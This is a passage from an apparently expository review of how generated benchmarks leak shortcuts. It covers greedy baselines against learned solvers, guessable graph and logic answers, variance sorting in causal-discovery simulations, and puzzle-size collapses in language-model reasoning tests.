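Schuetz and Brubaker (2023), in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, answered that greedy rules are expected to do well on sparse graphs and that one type of graph is not a universal benchmark. They added that their network could beat greedy algorithms at graph colouring, especially on dense graphs. These points are reasonable, but they do not support the claim about independent sets. If greedy rules are known to do well on these graphs, the original study should have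 included one for comparison.

Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) later tested many more settings in *Unrealized Expectations*, varying the size and density of the graphs. They compared six newer AI-inspired methods with the greedy rule and KaMIS, a strong conventional solver. They note that most papers on AI methods for this problem leave out the greedy rule. The table gives the average size of the set found by each of the greedy rule, the better version of KaMIS (ReduMIS) and the four methods that learn from training graphs.

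| Graphs | Greedy | ReduMIS | LwD | LTFT | DIFUSCO | DiffUCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 nodes, 10 neighbours on average | 303.3 | 316.1 | 311.3 | 297.0 | 303.9 | 311.7 |
| Random, 1,000 nodes, 100 neighbours on average | 60.6 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 55.4 | 63.6 |
| From Model RB, 800–1,200 nodes | 39.2 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 38.3 | 36.2 | 38.9 |
| Reddit discussions | 350.7 | 350.7 | 350.7 | 343.4 | 350.7 | 350.7 |

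On the large graphs from Model RB, all four learned methods did worse than the greedy rule. The greedy rule and the learned methods each took the best of 20 runs. The greedy rule ran on one processor thread, while the learned methods ran on graphics cards after up to 96 hours of training. DiffUCO is at a disadvantage in the second row because it trained on graphs generated with different settings.

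LTFT builds its set one node at a time, so Wu and colleagues could check which nodes it chose. On most random graphs with 30 or more neighbours per node, it chose a node with the fewest neighbours in over 85% of steps, so it had apparently learned something close to the greedy rule.

Real data are not necessarily harder than random data, as the Reddit row shows. The greedy rule reached the best result there, so those graphs cannot separate a good solver from a trivial one. Wu and colleagues found few harder real-world collections with enough graphs for training, so they relied mainly on random graphs.

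FrontierCO, Feng and colleagues' collection of problems from competitions and public archives, addresses this by selecting for difficulty. Its hard sets, unlike its easy ones, contain problems that are still open or take a great deal of computation to solve. The best of three AI agents that write and improve their own solver programs had an average gap to the best known solutions of 7% on the easy sets and 19% on the hard ones, across eight types of problem. An invalid solution counts as a gap of 100%, so these averages include failures as well as poor solutions. One agent found better independent sets than the conventional solver KaMIS on the easy graphs, and another beat the leading conventional solver on the hard vehicle-routing problems.

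Feng and colleagues also removed the neural network from two hybrid solvers to separate its contribution from that of the rule around it. On the easy travelling salesman problems, the simple improvement rule alone had a gap of 20%, compared with 4% with the network. So the network had learned something useful, although the best conventional solver had a gap of 0.03%.

The hard sets include some generated instances. The hard independent-set graphs come from BHOSLib, a library built with Model RB at the density where solutions become rare. They have at most 4,000 nodes, while some of the easy graphs have almost eight million. Random generation can evidently produce difficult problems if someone chooses the settings for that purpose.

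A graph on which the greedy rule fails can still be trivial in another way. Wu and colleagues also tested Barabási–Albert graphs, which grow by adding nodes one at a time and linking each to k existing nodes, favouring those that already have many links. With 3,000 nodes and k = 500, the greedy rule found sets of 141 nodes and ReduMIS found sets of 500. With 10,000 nodes and k = 1,500, the greedy rule found 67 and ReduMIS found 1,500. The best result equals k in both cases, probably because common versions of this generator start with k unconnected nodes, which form an independent set. These nodes also collect many links as the graph grows, so a rule that picks nodes with few neighbours passes over them.

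If the generator worked this way throughout, the starting nodes in the graphs with 10,000 nodes and k = 500 would form an independent set of 500. ReduMIS found sets of only 217.5 nodes on average, and no other method did better. Someone who knew how the generator numbers its nodes could more than double the best solver's result by returning the first 500.

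## Answers that can be guessed from how a question was generated

Generated questions that are hard to solve can also be easy to guess for simpler reasons than the numbering of nodes. The same answer may be right nearly every time, or the answer may correlate with something easy to count, such as the number of rules in a logic puzzle.

### When one answer is usually right

Suppose a generator makes graphs with 20 nodes and links each pair of nodes with probability 0.3. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any suite. The question is whether the graph is connected, meaning that a route exists between every two nodes. When a graph isn't connected, the most likely reason is that some node has no links. A given node has no links with probability 0.7¹⁹, or about 0.11%, so a graph has 0.023 such nodes on average. Larger isolated groups are much rarer. At least 97% of the graphs are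 therefore connected, and a program that always answers "yes" scores at least that much. If the question is only whether a route exists between two random nodes, "yes" is right 99.8% of the time.

Asking for a number helps less than one might expect. Let the question be how many links the shortest route between two random nodes has. The answer is 1 with probability 0.3. Otherwise, each of the other 18 nodes has links to both with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so the answer is 2 with probability

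0.7 × (1 − 0.91¹⁸) ≈ 0.57.

Always answering "2" is thus right about 57% of the time. A better rule is to answer "1" if the prompt lists a link between the two nodes and "2" if it doesn't, which is right 87% of the time. With 50 nodes and the same link probability, these figures rise to 69% and 99%. Guessing therefore becomes more accurate on larger graphs, which are supposed to make the task harder.

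In *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) built the NLGraph suite from random graphs of this kind. They removed the simplest shortcut by discarding surplus connectivity questions until half had the answer "yes". They also balanced the questions about whether a graph contains a cycle, using graphs without cycles for the "no" half and adding links to those same graphs for the "yes" half. A graph with at least as many links as nodes always contains a cycle, so counting links may be enough to answer many of these questions. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 apparently did not use this clue when given only the question, since it scored exactly 50% at all three difficulty levels, the same as a constant answer would.

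For connectivity, the researchers suspected a different clue. A node with many links appears many times in the prompt and is also more likely to have a route to any other node, so a model could count mentions instead of tracing routes. They wrote two sets of 120 questions where this rule fails. In the first, each question asks about the two ends of a chain, which have only one link each although a route connects them. In the second, the two nodes are in separate, densely linked groups, so the prompt mentions them often although no route connects them. The last column of the table averages the results on these two sets.

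| Prompt | Ordinary questions | Chains (always "yes") | Dense groups (always "no") | Average of special sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 75% | 52% | 61% | 56% |
| Solved examples | 83% | 45% | 73% | 59% |
| Examples with reasoning | 85% | 41% | 85% | 63% |
| Same, with a vote over five answers | 83% | 44% | 83% | 64% |
| Instruction to reason, no examples | 66% | 93% | 53% | 73% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the model relied on spurious correlations. The large drops on chains fit this, but counting mentions should also have caused failures on the dense groups, where accuracy hardly changed when the prompt included reasoned examples. Because every chain question has the answer "yes" and every dense-group question "no", a general tendency to answer "no" would produce the same pattern. Long chains are also harder to trace, which could explain some of the drop. Averaging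 accuracy over the two sets cancels out a fixed preference for one answer. On this average, the instruction to reason without examples was the best prompt, although it was the worst on ordinary questions.

A suite can avoid constant answers by asking for the route itself. NLGraph does this in its shortest-path task, where links have different lengths. Choosing a valid route at random succeeded only 6% to 7% of the time.

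In *SPARK*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a newer suite with 1,500 algorithmic questions, including some on connectivity and shortest paths. A solver computes every answer, and each question comes with a difficulty score and its length. Harder graphs take more text to describe, so length can distort comparisons between easy and hard questions. Their description of the suite omits how often each answer occurs. Qwen3-8B scored 20% on the algorithmic questions, far below the 50% that a constant answer would get on balanced yes-or-no questions. Either most of the questions need more than a "yes" or "no", or the model often failed to give a usable answer.

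### Counting rules instead of applying them

A clue in a question can predict its answer even when "yes" and "no" answers are equally common overall. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this with simple logic problems. A problem might include the facts that Alice is happy and careful, the rule that anyone happy and careful is kind, and the question of whether Alice is kind. The answer is "true" if the statement follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise.

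In monotonic logic, adding facts or rules never makes a provable statement unprovable, so statements tend to be provable more often in problems with more rules. Similarly, the number of clauses predicts whether a random formula is satisfiable. In one dataset of such logic problems, the answer was "true" for 50% of problems with 38 rules and 93% of problems with 80 rules, so a program could often guess the answer from the number of rules alone.

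The researchers generated problems in two ways. Rule-Priority draws random facts and rules, then computes the answer. Label-Priority first labels each statement true or false, then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. Both methods can produce every allowed problem, but with different probabilities. The researchers generated 560,000 problems with each method, held some back for testing, and used the rest to train BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The table shows BERT's accuracy by the number of reasoning steps a problem needs.

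| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Anyone who tested BERT only on problems generated the same way as its training data would have concluded that it could reason. Its failures on problems from the other method were not due to its size, because the researchers set its parameters by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps. Training on problems from both methods helped at first, but accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55% after a small change to the Label-Priority method.

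To test whether BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the Rule-Priority data in which "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. The original model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this version. A model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step Label-Priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model. The number of rules explains part of the failure, but most of the gap remained.

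Removing several clues at once with this method requires generating many more problems than are kept. If a share q of the problems in a group has the rarer answer, the generator has to draw 1/(2q) times as many problems and discard the surplus to make both answers equally common without shrinking the group. Among problems with 15 facts, about 9% are "false", so the factor is a little over 5. Among those whose rules also have a certain average length, the share is 2.5% and the factor is 20. If the number of rules is also fixed at 58, the share falls to 0.9% and the factor rises to 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such clues is infeasible, partly because nobody can list them all.

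The argument about computation is weaker than the argument about unknown clues. A generator could ask two questions about each set of facts and rules, one with the answer "true" and one with "false". The numbers of facts and rules would then be the same for both answers, with little extra computation. But clues in the question itself would remain. For example, a statement that is the conclusion of five rules is more likely to be provable than one that is the conclusion of a single rule.

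*RobustLR* (2022), a logic suite, uses a similar idea. Its rules include negation, which lets its designers control exactly how many statements are true and how many are false for each set of rules. A third answer, "unknown", is harder to control, so they generate extra sets of rules and discard those with a skewed mix of answers.

### When every puzzle must have exactly one solution

Designers often keep only puzzles with exactly one solution because they are easy to mark. This filter can make the answers easier to guess.

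In a small example, two people are each either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Each makes one of six statements: the other is a knight, the other is a knave, both are knights, both are knaves, at least one is a knight, or at least one is a knave. Of the 36 possible puzzles, 12 have no solution, 10 have several and 14 have exactly one. If a generator keeps only those 14, the answer is always one knight and one knave. Each statement has opposite truth values when both are knights and when both are knaves, so if "both knights" is a solution, "both knaves" is too, and the reverse. The filter removes any such puzzle. Someone who knows this can guess the full answer half the time instead of a quarter. Puzzles with more people and more varied statements probably have weaker patterns, but designers can check for them by tabulating the answers before and after filtering.

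When exactly one answer is guaranteed to be correct, a solver can also find it by eliminating the others. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ScaleLogic, a generator of logic problems for training language models. Each problem lists facts, rules and several candidate statements, exactly one of which follows from the facts and rules. The generator first builds a complete proof for every candidate, working backwards from the conclusion. It then breaks all but one of the proofs by removing one fact or rule from each or, in versions with negation, by changing one "is" to "is not" or the reverse.

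To guard against shortcuts, the designers chose the damaged fact or rule at random, shuffled everything, and used random five-letter strings as properties so that world knowledge would not help. They also checked 1,000 problems from each configuration with an independent logic solver and confirmed that each problem had exactly one provable candidate.

Some clues may still remain. In the version that adds negation but not "or", every mention of a property in an intact proof has the same form, either "Alice is abcde" or "Alice is not abcde". Changing one mention makes the property appear in both forms. A solver that spots this mismatch can follow the rules from there to a candidate and rule it out without checking the rest of its proof. Removing a fact leaves a condition that nothing satisfies, although the generator's distractor rules can also have unsatisfied conditions. Elimination still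 takes several steps, so these problems are not necessarily trivial, but it can take much less work than verifying a large proof. Testing a program that searches only for mismatches and unsatisfied conditions could show how much these clues help.

Results on other tests suggest that models trained on ScaleLogic learn more than clues specific to its generator. Training on the most expressive version of ScaleLogic raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning by up to 10.7 points. Tricks for finding damaged proofs would hardly help on those benchmarks, though practice at working through long problems might.

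### Causal order from variance

Causal discovery researchers found a leaked clue that affected comparisons between well-known algorithms. A causal discovery algorithm estimates from a table of measurements which variables cause which. It outputs a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Real data with a known causal graph are rare, so most tests use simulated data. A typical generator draws a random graph without cycles, gives each arrow a random weight, and computes each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise.

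Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that variance tends to grow from causes to effects in such simulations. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, the kind of graph just described.) Take a chain A → B → C with weights of 1.5 and noise of variance 1. The variances are:

- A: 1
- B: 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25
- C: 1.5² × 3.25 + 1 ≈ 8.31

Sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning.

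Their measure of this effect, varsortability, is the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting as half. A value of 1/2 means that variance predicts causal order no better than a random guess. The chain has three paths, A to B, B to C and A to C, and variance rises along all of them, so its varsortability is 1. The measure depends on the units. If someone records A in a unit one tenth as large, its variance becomes 100. Variance then rises only from B to C, so varsortability falls to 1/3 even though the causes are the same.

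Common settings draw weights with absolute values between 0.5 and 2. Two-thirds of these absolute values exceed 1, which gives an effect a higher variance than its cause unless other paths between the two partly cancel the direct one. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in all the linear settings tested and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

They then tested a simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from those before it, and keeps only the useful predictors as causes. On linear simulations, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms that had achieved surprisingly good results. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS and one of the two versions of GOLEM did far worse. On a real dataset of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57, and the algorithms that had done well on simulations had no consistent advantage.

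The reason is easiest to see in NOTEARS, which looks for a graph with a small total squared error. For A and B alone, the arrow A → B leaves an error of 1 for A and 1 for B, a total of 2. The arrow B → A leaves 3.25 for B and 0.31 for A, a total of 3.56, so the method favors the correct direction. With A in the smaller unit, the total is 101 for A → B and 34 for B → A, so it favors the wrong direction.

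Some developers now check their own generators for this problem. *Composable Causality* (2026), a toolkit for simulating data over time, reports a varsortability of 0.93 for its basic benchmark. Sorting the variables by variance and then running a regression gave an F1 score (a measure of correctly found arrows, with a maximum of 1) of 0.93, while the specialised method DYNOTEARS scored 0.99. The toolkit also includes the same regression with the variables in random order, which shows how much the sorting contributes. The variance order had a noticeable effect in six of the nine versions of the generator, but none on methods that ignore the scale of the data.

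### Clues that survive rescaling

Rescaling every variable to variance 1 after the simulation removes the differences in variance but leaves the correlations unchanged. In the chain, noise makes up a smaller share of each successive variable, so neighbouring variables become more strongly correlated further down. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald used this pattern to guess the direction of a chain correctly from rescaled data more often than chance.

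*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) builds a baseline on a related pattern. A variable's R², the share of its variance that all the others can explain, tends to rise along the causal order and does not depend on units, so the baseline sorts variables by R². This is less reliable than sorting by variance in the short chain, where R² is 69% for A, 91% for B and 88% for C. Sorting by R² therefore puts A first but swaps B and C.

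In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) proposed a generator that rescales each variable before using it to compute the next one, so variance cannot build up. The table compares the methods on the chain.

| Data | Variances of A, B and C | Correlation of A and B | Correlation of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 3.25, 8.31 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Rescaled at the end | 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
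| Rescaled at each step | 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In the last row, the data look the same from both ends, so the correlations no longer show the causal direction. Another generator, from *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024), also lowers R²-sortability, which measures how closely the R² order matches the causal order.

These remedies change the numbers but not the underlying random graph, which can also contain a clue to the causal order. In *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) count each variable's relatives, which are the variables that share an ancestor with it. Each variable counts as its own ancestor. If A and B are independent causes of C, then A and B each share an ancestor with C but not with each other. C therefore correlates with two other variables, while A and B each correlate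 only with C. The number of relatives never falls from cause to effect, and in many random graphs it usually rises.

A baseline that sorts variables by their estimated number of relatives did remarkably well on graphs with one or two arrows per variable, a very common choice in published tests. Rescaling at each step didn't remove this clue, and neither did two other generators designed to remove earlier clues. In the same experiments, R² remained informative in some data rescaled at each step, especially in graphs where a few variables have many arrows. The number of relatives doesn't help order the variables in the chain, because all three are relatives of one another.

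The structure of the graph can also determine which algorithm wins. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, compared FLOP, which finds only the arrow directions that correlations can settle, with DirectLiNGAM, which also uses the shape of the noise distribution. They set FLOP's remaining directions at random. In sparse random graphs with 50 variables, few directions had to be guessed, and FLOP won even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. In chains of 50 variables, correlations settle none of the directions, and DirectLiNGAM won.

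Kugler and colleagues argue that removing one such artifact creates another. For example, rescaling at each step restricts the strength of the causal effects and may make the data harder for algorithms that depend on clear correlations. They conjecture that no benchmark can be neutral, and suggest treating sortability as an assumption that some real data may satisfy. A researcher with good reason to think variance grows from cause to effect can sort the variables by variance. But an algorithm that does well only because of this pattern should not get credit for solving the general problem.

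Evidence from real data is mixed. The 2026 study of relatives found sortability values from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.96 in causal graphs from real applications. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites work by Lohse and Wahl on two real systems, river flows and a physical device with known causes, which were at opposite extremes of sortability by variance and by a version of R². It takes this as a sign that the patterns in simulations are unrealistic, while Kugler and colleagues cite the same researchers as evidence that sortability can be real. Both can be right, since a pattern can hold in one real system and be reversed in another. A simulation in which variance nearly always grows along the causal order represents only the systems where the pattern holds.

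## Puzzles that are easy for a program but not for a language model

A short program can instantly solve some puzzles that a language model gets wrong, because the model has to write out every step and a single mistake ruins the answer. But a model may recall the answer to a famous puzzle that a program would have to search for. Designers who set difficulty by the amount of computation a program needs can therefore overestimate or underestimate how hard a puzzle is for a model.

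### One rule for a thousand moves

In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

A program can find these moves without search. On odd-numbered moves, it shifts the smallest disk one step in a fixed cycle, which is peg 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1 if N is odd, and the reverse if N is even. On even-numbered moves, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. It solves ten disks in well under a second.

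A model that knows the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi still has to apply it 1,023 times without a mistake to move ten disks. If it gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, it solves a puzzle with N disks with probability p^(2^N − 1). Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. With accuracy fixed at 99.3% per move, performance would still appear to collapse suddenly as disks are added: the model would solve four disks 90% of the time, five 80%, six 64%, seven 41%, eight 17% and nine 3%.

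*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar collapse. The Apple researchers gave reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 four puzzles to solve without tools, with 25 attempts at each size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size on every puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, it began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time and almost never solved the nine-disk one, which is very close to the figures above.

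The researchers concluded that the models had a fundamental limitation in reasoning, but occasional slips would explain some of their evidence equally well. They point out that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100, only a tenth of the way through the solution. A model that gets 1% of its moves wrong will make its first mistake around move 100 on average, however long the solution is.

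DeepSeek-R1 also failed when it was set to always choose its most likely next token (a word or part of a word), which removes randomness from its output. It failed at eight disks, slightly earlier than before. Random sampling therefore did not cause the failure, though a model without randomness can still make mistakes.

Two other findings are harder to explain by slips. The models wrote less reasoning once a puzzle passed the size where they began to fail. Giving them the algorithm also did not help. This second finding is weaker than it sounds, because the models probably already knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers therefore repeated the test on Checker Jumping, where N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell. But the algorithm they supplied was a brute-force search that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends, and carrying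 it out in writing could take more work than solving the puzzle directly.

### River crossings with no solution

Another of the four puzzles, River Crossing, has N actors and their N agents on one bank of a river, with a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The original tests used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more than three.

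The models did worst on River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. But it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and often made its first mistake around the fourth crossing. Three pairs are trivial for a program because six people and a boat can each be on either bank, which gives only 2⁷ = 128 positions to search.

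*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. The original tests included these sizes and counted every answer as a failure. These instances were broken because the checker accepted only a list of moves, and no valid list existed. An exhaustive search of the 8,192 positions for six pairs would have revealed the problem before any model was tested.

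Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens on the Tower of Hanoi. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. This is a valid objection to the largest puzzles in the original tests, but it doesn't explain failures at eight disks, whose 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen says models stop before they reach the limit, and the reply quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

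In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed River Crossing instances with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi instances with more than 12 disks. Their main results still hold, because the models had already failed on smaller, solvable puzzles.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and restarted from the resulting position, so no single answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length was not the whole explanation. When two copies of the model took turns proposing moves, they did worse, struggling from four disks on. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

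The River Crossing tests used only solvable puzzles: up to three pairs with a two-person boat, up to five pairs with a three-person boat, and any number of pairs with a four-person boat. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

A boat for four makes the puzzle trivial, so the result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Nobody is separated from their agent, and this takes 2N − 3 crossings for N pairs, or 197 for 100 pairs. With a boat for three, this method doesn't work, and the solver has to find a sequence in which some pairs split up safely. The number of pairs is therefore a poor difficulty parameter unless the designer also controls the size of the boat.

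### Writing the program instead of the moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges having run too few trials for a reliable estimate. Listing the 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

This shows that the models could produce the algorithm but could not reliably carry it out over hundreds of moves. Producing it is weak evidence that they can plan, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and they could have recalled the code. Shojaee and colleagues defended their ban on tools for a similar reason, comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students integrate by hand although software could do it, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to test the student.

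Tests with and without tools are both legitimate, but they measure different skills. If a model can run code, instances that are easy for a solver become easy for the model too, as happened when GPT-4 Turbo passed logical formulas to a standard solver. For such a model, a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks is no harder than one with three. Scores with and without tools are therefore not comparable, even on identical instances.

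### Steps that voting can and cannot fix

Later work got much further without letting the model run code. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. It called a language model separately for each move and repeated the call until one answer led the others by a large enough count.

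A short calculation shows why this works. Suppose each call gives the right move with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong move. If calls are independent and continue until one answer leads by k votes, the right move wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Voting corrects occasional mistakes. With p = 0.92 and k = 6, the wrong move wins the vote only about once in 2.3 million decisions. But if the model is usually wrong, voting makes it wrong more often. With p = 0.4 and the same k, the right move wins 8% of the time, compared with 40% for a single call.

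Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the optimal strategy for two puzzles and asked for one move per call. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. On Checker Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but a few had error rates above 50%. These difficult moves appeared at 12 checkers per colour for o4-mini and at 15 for GPT-5.2. Checker Jumping was harder for this method even though a game with 12 checkers per colour takes 168 moves, compared with 4,095 for the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks.

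The difficult moves also differed between models, so a designer could not have predicted them from the puzzle alone. Asking o4-mini for one move at a time had failed beyond 11 checkers per colour. Asking it to plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and combining plans made from neighbouring positions, let it solve games with 13.

Newer models still lose accuracy on larger puzzles when they work alone. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle.

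They had proposed that a model with a genuine algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop would suggest pattern matching. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, the same p^(2^N − 1) as above, falls abruptly even for a model that follows the right algorithm and rarely makes a mistake. The size at which a model fails is useful information, but the steepness of the drop doesn't show how the model was solving the puzzle. Newer, stronger models may well fail only at larger sizes.

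### Simple tasks made longer

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses generated tasks that are tedious for people but not difficult. In one, a model counts how often each of several words appears in a paragraph. In another, it chooses which of four assignments makes a logical formula true. The proof-tree tasks are arithmetic stories about people who exchange objects, with irrelevant people and sentences mixed in. In the travel-planning task, the model must find a route through a required number of cities within a budget.

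The table shows three models' accuracy at the smallest and largest settings in the published results. In all tasks but the logic one, an instance counts as solved if any of five attempts is correct.

| Task | Smallest setting | Largest setting | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counting | 1 word, minimum length 50 | 6 words, minimum length 150 | 100% → 95% | 95% → 35% | 100% → 30% |
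| Logic, 16 propositions | Depth 4 | Depth 12 | 100% → 35% | 100% → 35% | 75% → 17% |
| Proof trees | 1 irrelevant person, no extra sentences | 6 people, 60 sentences | 50% → 30% | 75% → 35% | 58% → 0% |
| Travel planning | 10 cities, visit 5 | 20 cities, visit 8 | 100% → 75% | 90% → 5% | 34% → 0% |

Counting words and evaluating a formula are trivial for a program at all these sizes, but the models failed on the larger ones. OpenAI's o1 still did well at word counting in the table, though it scored below 40% when counting three or more words in paragraphs of length 2,000.

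The amount of work also grows much faster than the depth. A formula that branches in two at every level has 16 endpoints at depth 4 and 4,096 at depth 12. Random guessing would score 25% on the logic task, so the best scores at depth 12 are only slightly above chance. Malek and colleagues observed that models looked for quick ways to rule out options, which worked only on small formulas. Longer inputs also made them overlook relevant statements.

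One result shows why designers should check difficulty settings against actual scores. On a related task, choosing the negation of a formula from four options, DeepSeek-R1 scored 15% at depth 4 and between 68% and 82% at depth 12. Deeper formulas are unlikely to be easier, and 15% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the low score seems more likely to come from a problem with the format of the model's answers.

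These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025. No later study here repeats the same tasks, but scores on other generated suites have risen substantially. On the frozen set in *ArgGYM*, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 34.5% of the problems, while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4%.

### Easy versions of famous puzzles

Malek and colleagues also studied the opposite case, in which a model solves a hard puzzle and then fails on an easy one. They collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each by hand to make the answer obvious.

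One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by 0 or 3. If all the chameleons were the same colour, the counts of the other two colours would both be zero, and so would their difference. The initial differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3, so the answer is no. In the easy version, there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all become maroon.

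Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 93.8% of the original puzzles correctly and 62.9% of the easy ones. OpenAI's o3 dropped from 87.6% to 74.2%. Models often reused parts of the original puzzle's solution. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes but relied on a remainder argument from the original and missed that chameleons of two colours could pair off.

The researchers then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting but the same logic, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans. All nine models tested did better on the rewritten versions, so the familiar wording was at least part of the problem.

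The gap may be closing in stronger models. On these 64 puzzles, o3 scored 73% on the originals and 75% on the easy versions, although rewording still raised its score to 80%. A generator that only changes the numbers in a famous puzzle may therefore be testing how well the model detects the change.

### What difficulty levels measure

Most generated suites set difficulty with a level or a few parameters and assume that higher values are harder for models. In Zeng and colleagues' suite, each type of problem has its own rule for turning a level into parameters, so level 3 in sorting is not comparable to level 3 in another task. Stojanovski and colleagues provide easy and hard settings for more than 100 generators, but the hard setting can be easier for models than the easy one, as it is for the 4×4 Sudoku.

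Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, use a single number to set the difficulty of 28 types of task, from planning to grammar, by controlling properties such as proof depth and plan length. Where a parameter must be a whole number, the generator rounds at random, so 3.4 becomes 3 in 60% of instances and 4 in the rest. They tested GPT-5 on 200 instances of each task at level 0 and 200 at level 5. Most tasks, but not all, were harder at level 5. The paper doesn't list the parameter values behind each level or report a trivial baseline.

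One of their tasks shows how a shortcut for a program may not be one for a model. The model must decide whether two shuffled lists contain the same elements, and the generator makes unequal pairs by adding, removing or replacing elements. If it changes one element and chooses evenly among the three operations, comparing the lengths of the lists detects two-thirds of the unequal pairs. A program can do this with almost no computation. A model must first count the elements in two long lists, and counting was one of the tasks that most models failed in the tests of Malek and colleagues.

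*ArgGYM* makes a weaker claim about its 15 levels, describing them as "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty". Accuracy still fell between the first five levels and the last five, from 88.1% to 76.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 45.2% to 16.0% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In 11 of the 12 tasks, the level had no detectable effect once the analysis controlled for the problems' structural properties, so it matters because of the structures it tends to produce. Comparing models on those structures directly would be more informative than comparing them by level.

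Errors in *ArgGYM* aren't independent either. In nearly all comparisons, models got more answers completely right than they would have if the same number of errors on individual parts had been independent. Their errors were concentrated in particular instances. The calculation used above for the Tower of Hanoi would therefore underestimate how often the models get a complete answer right.

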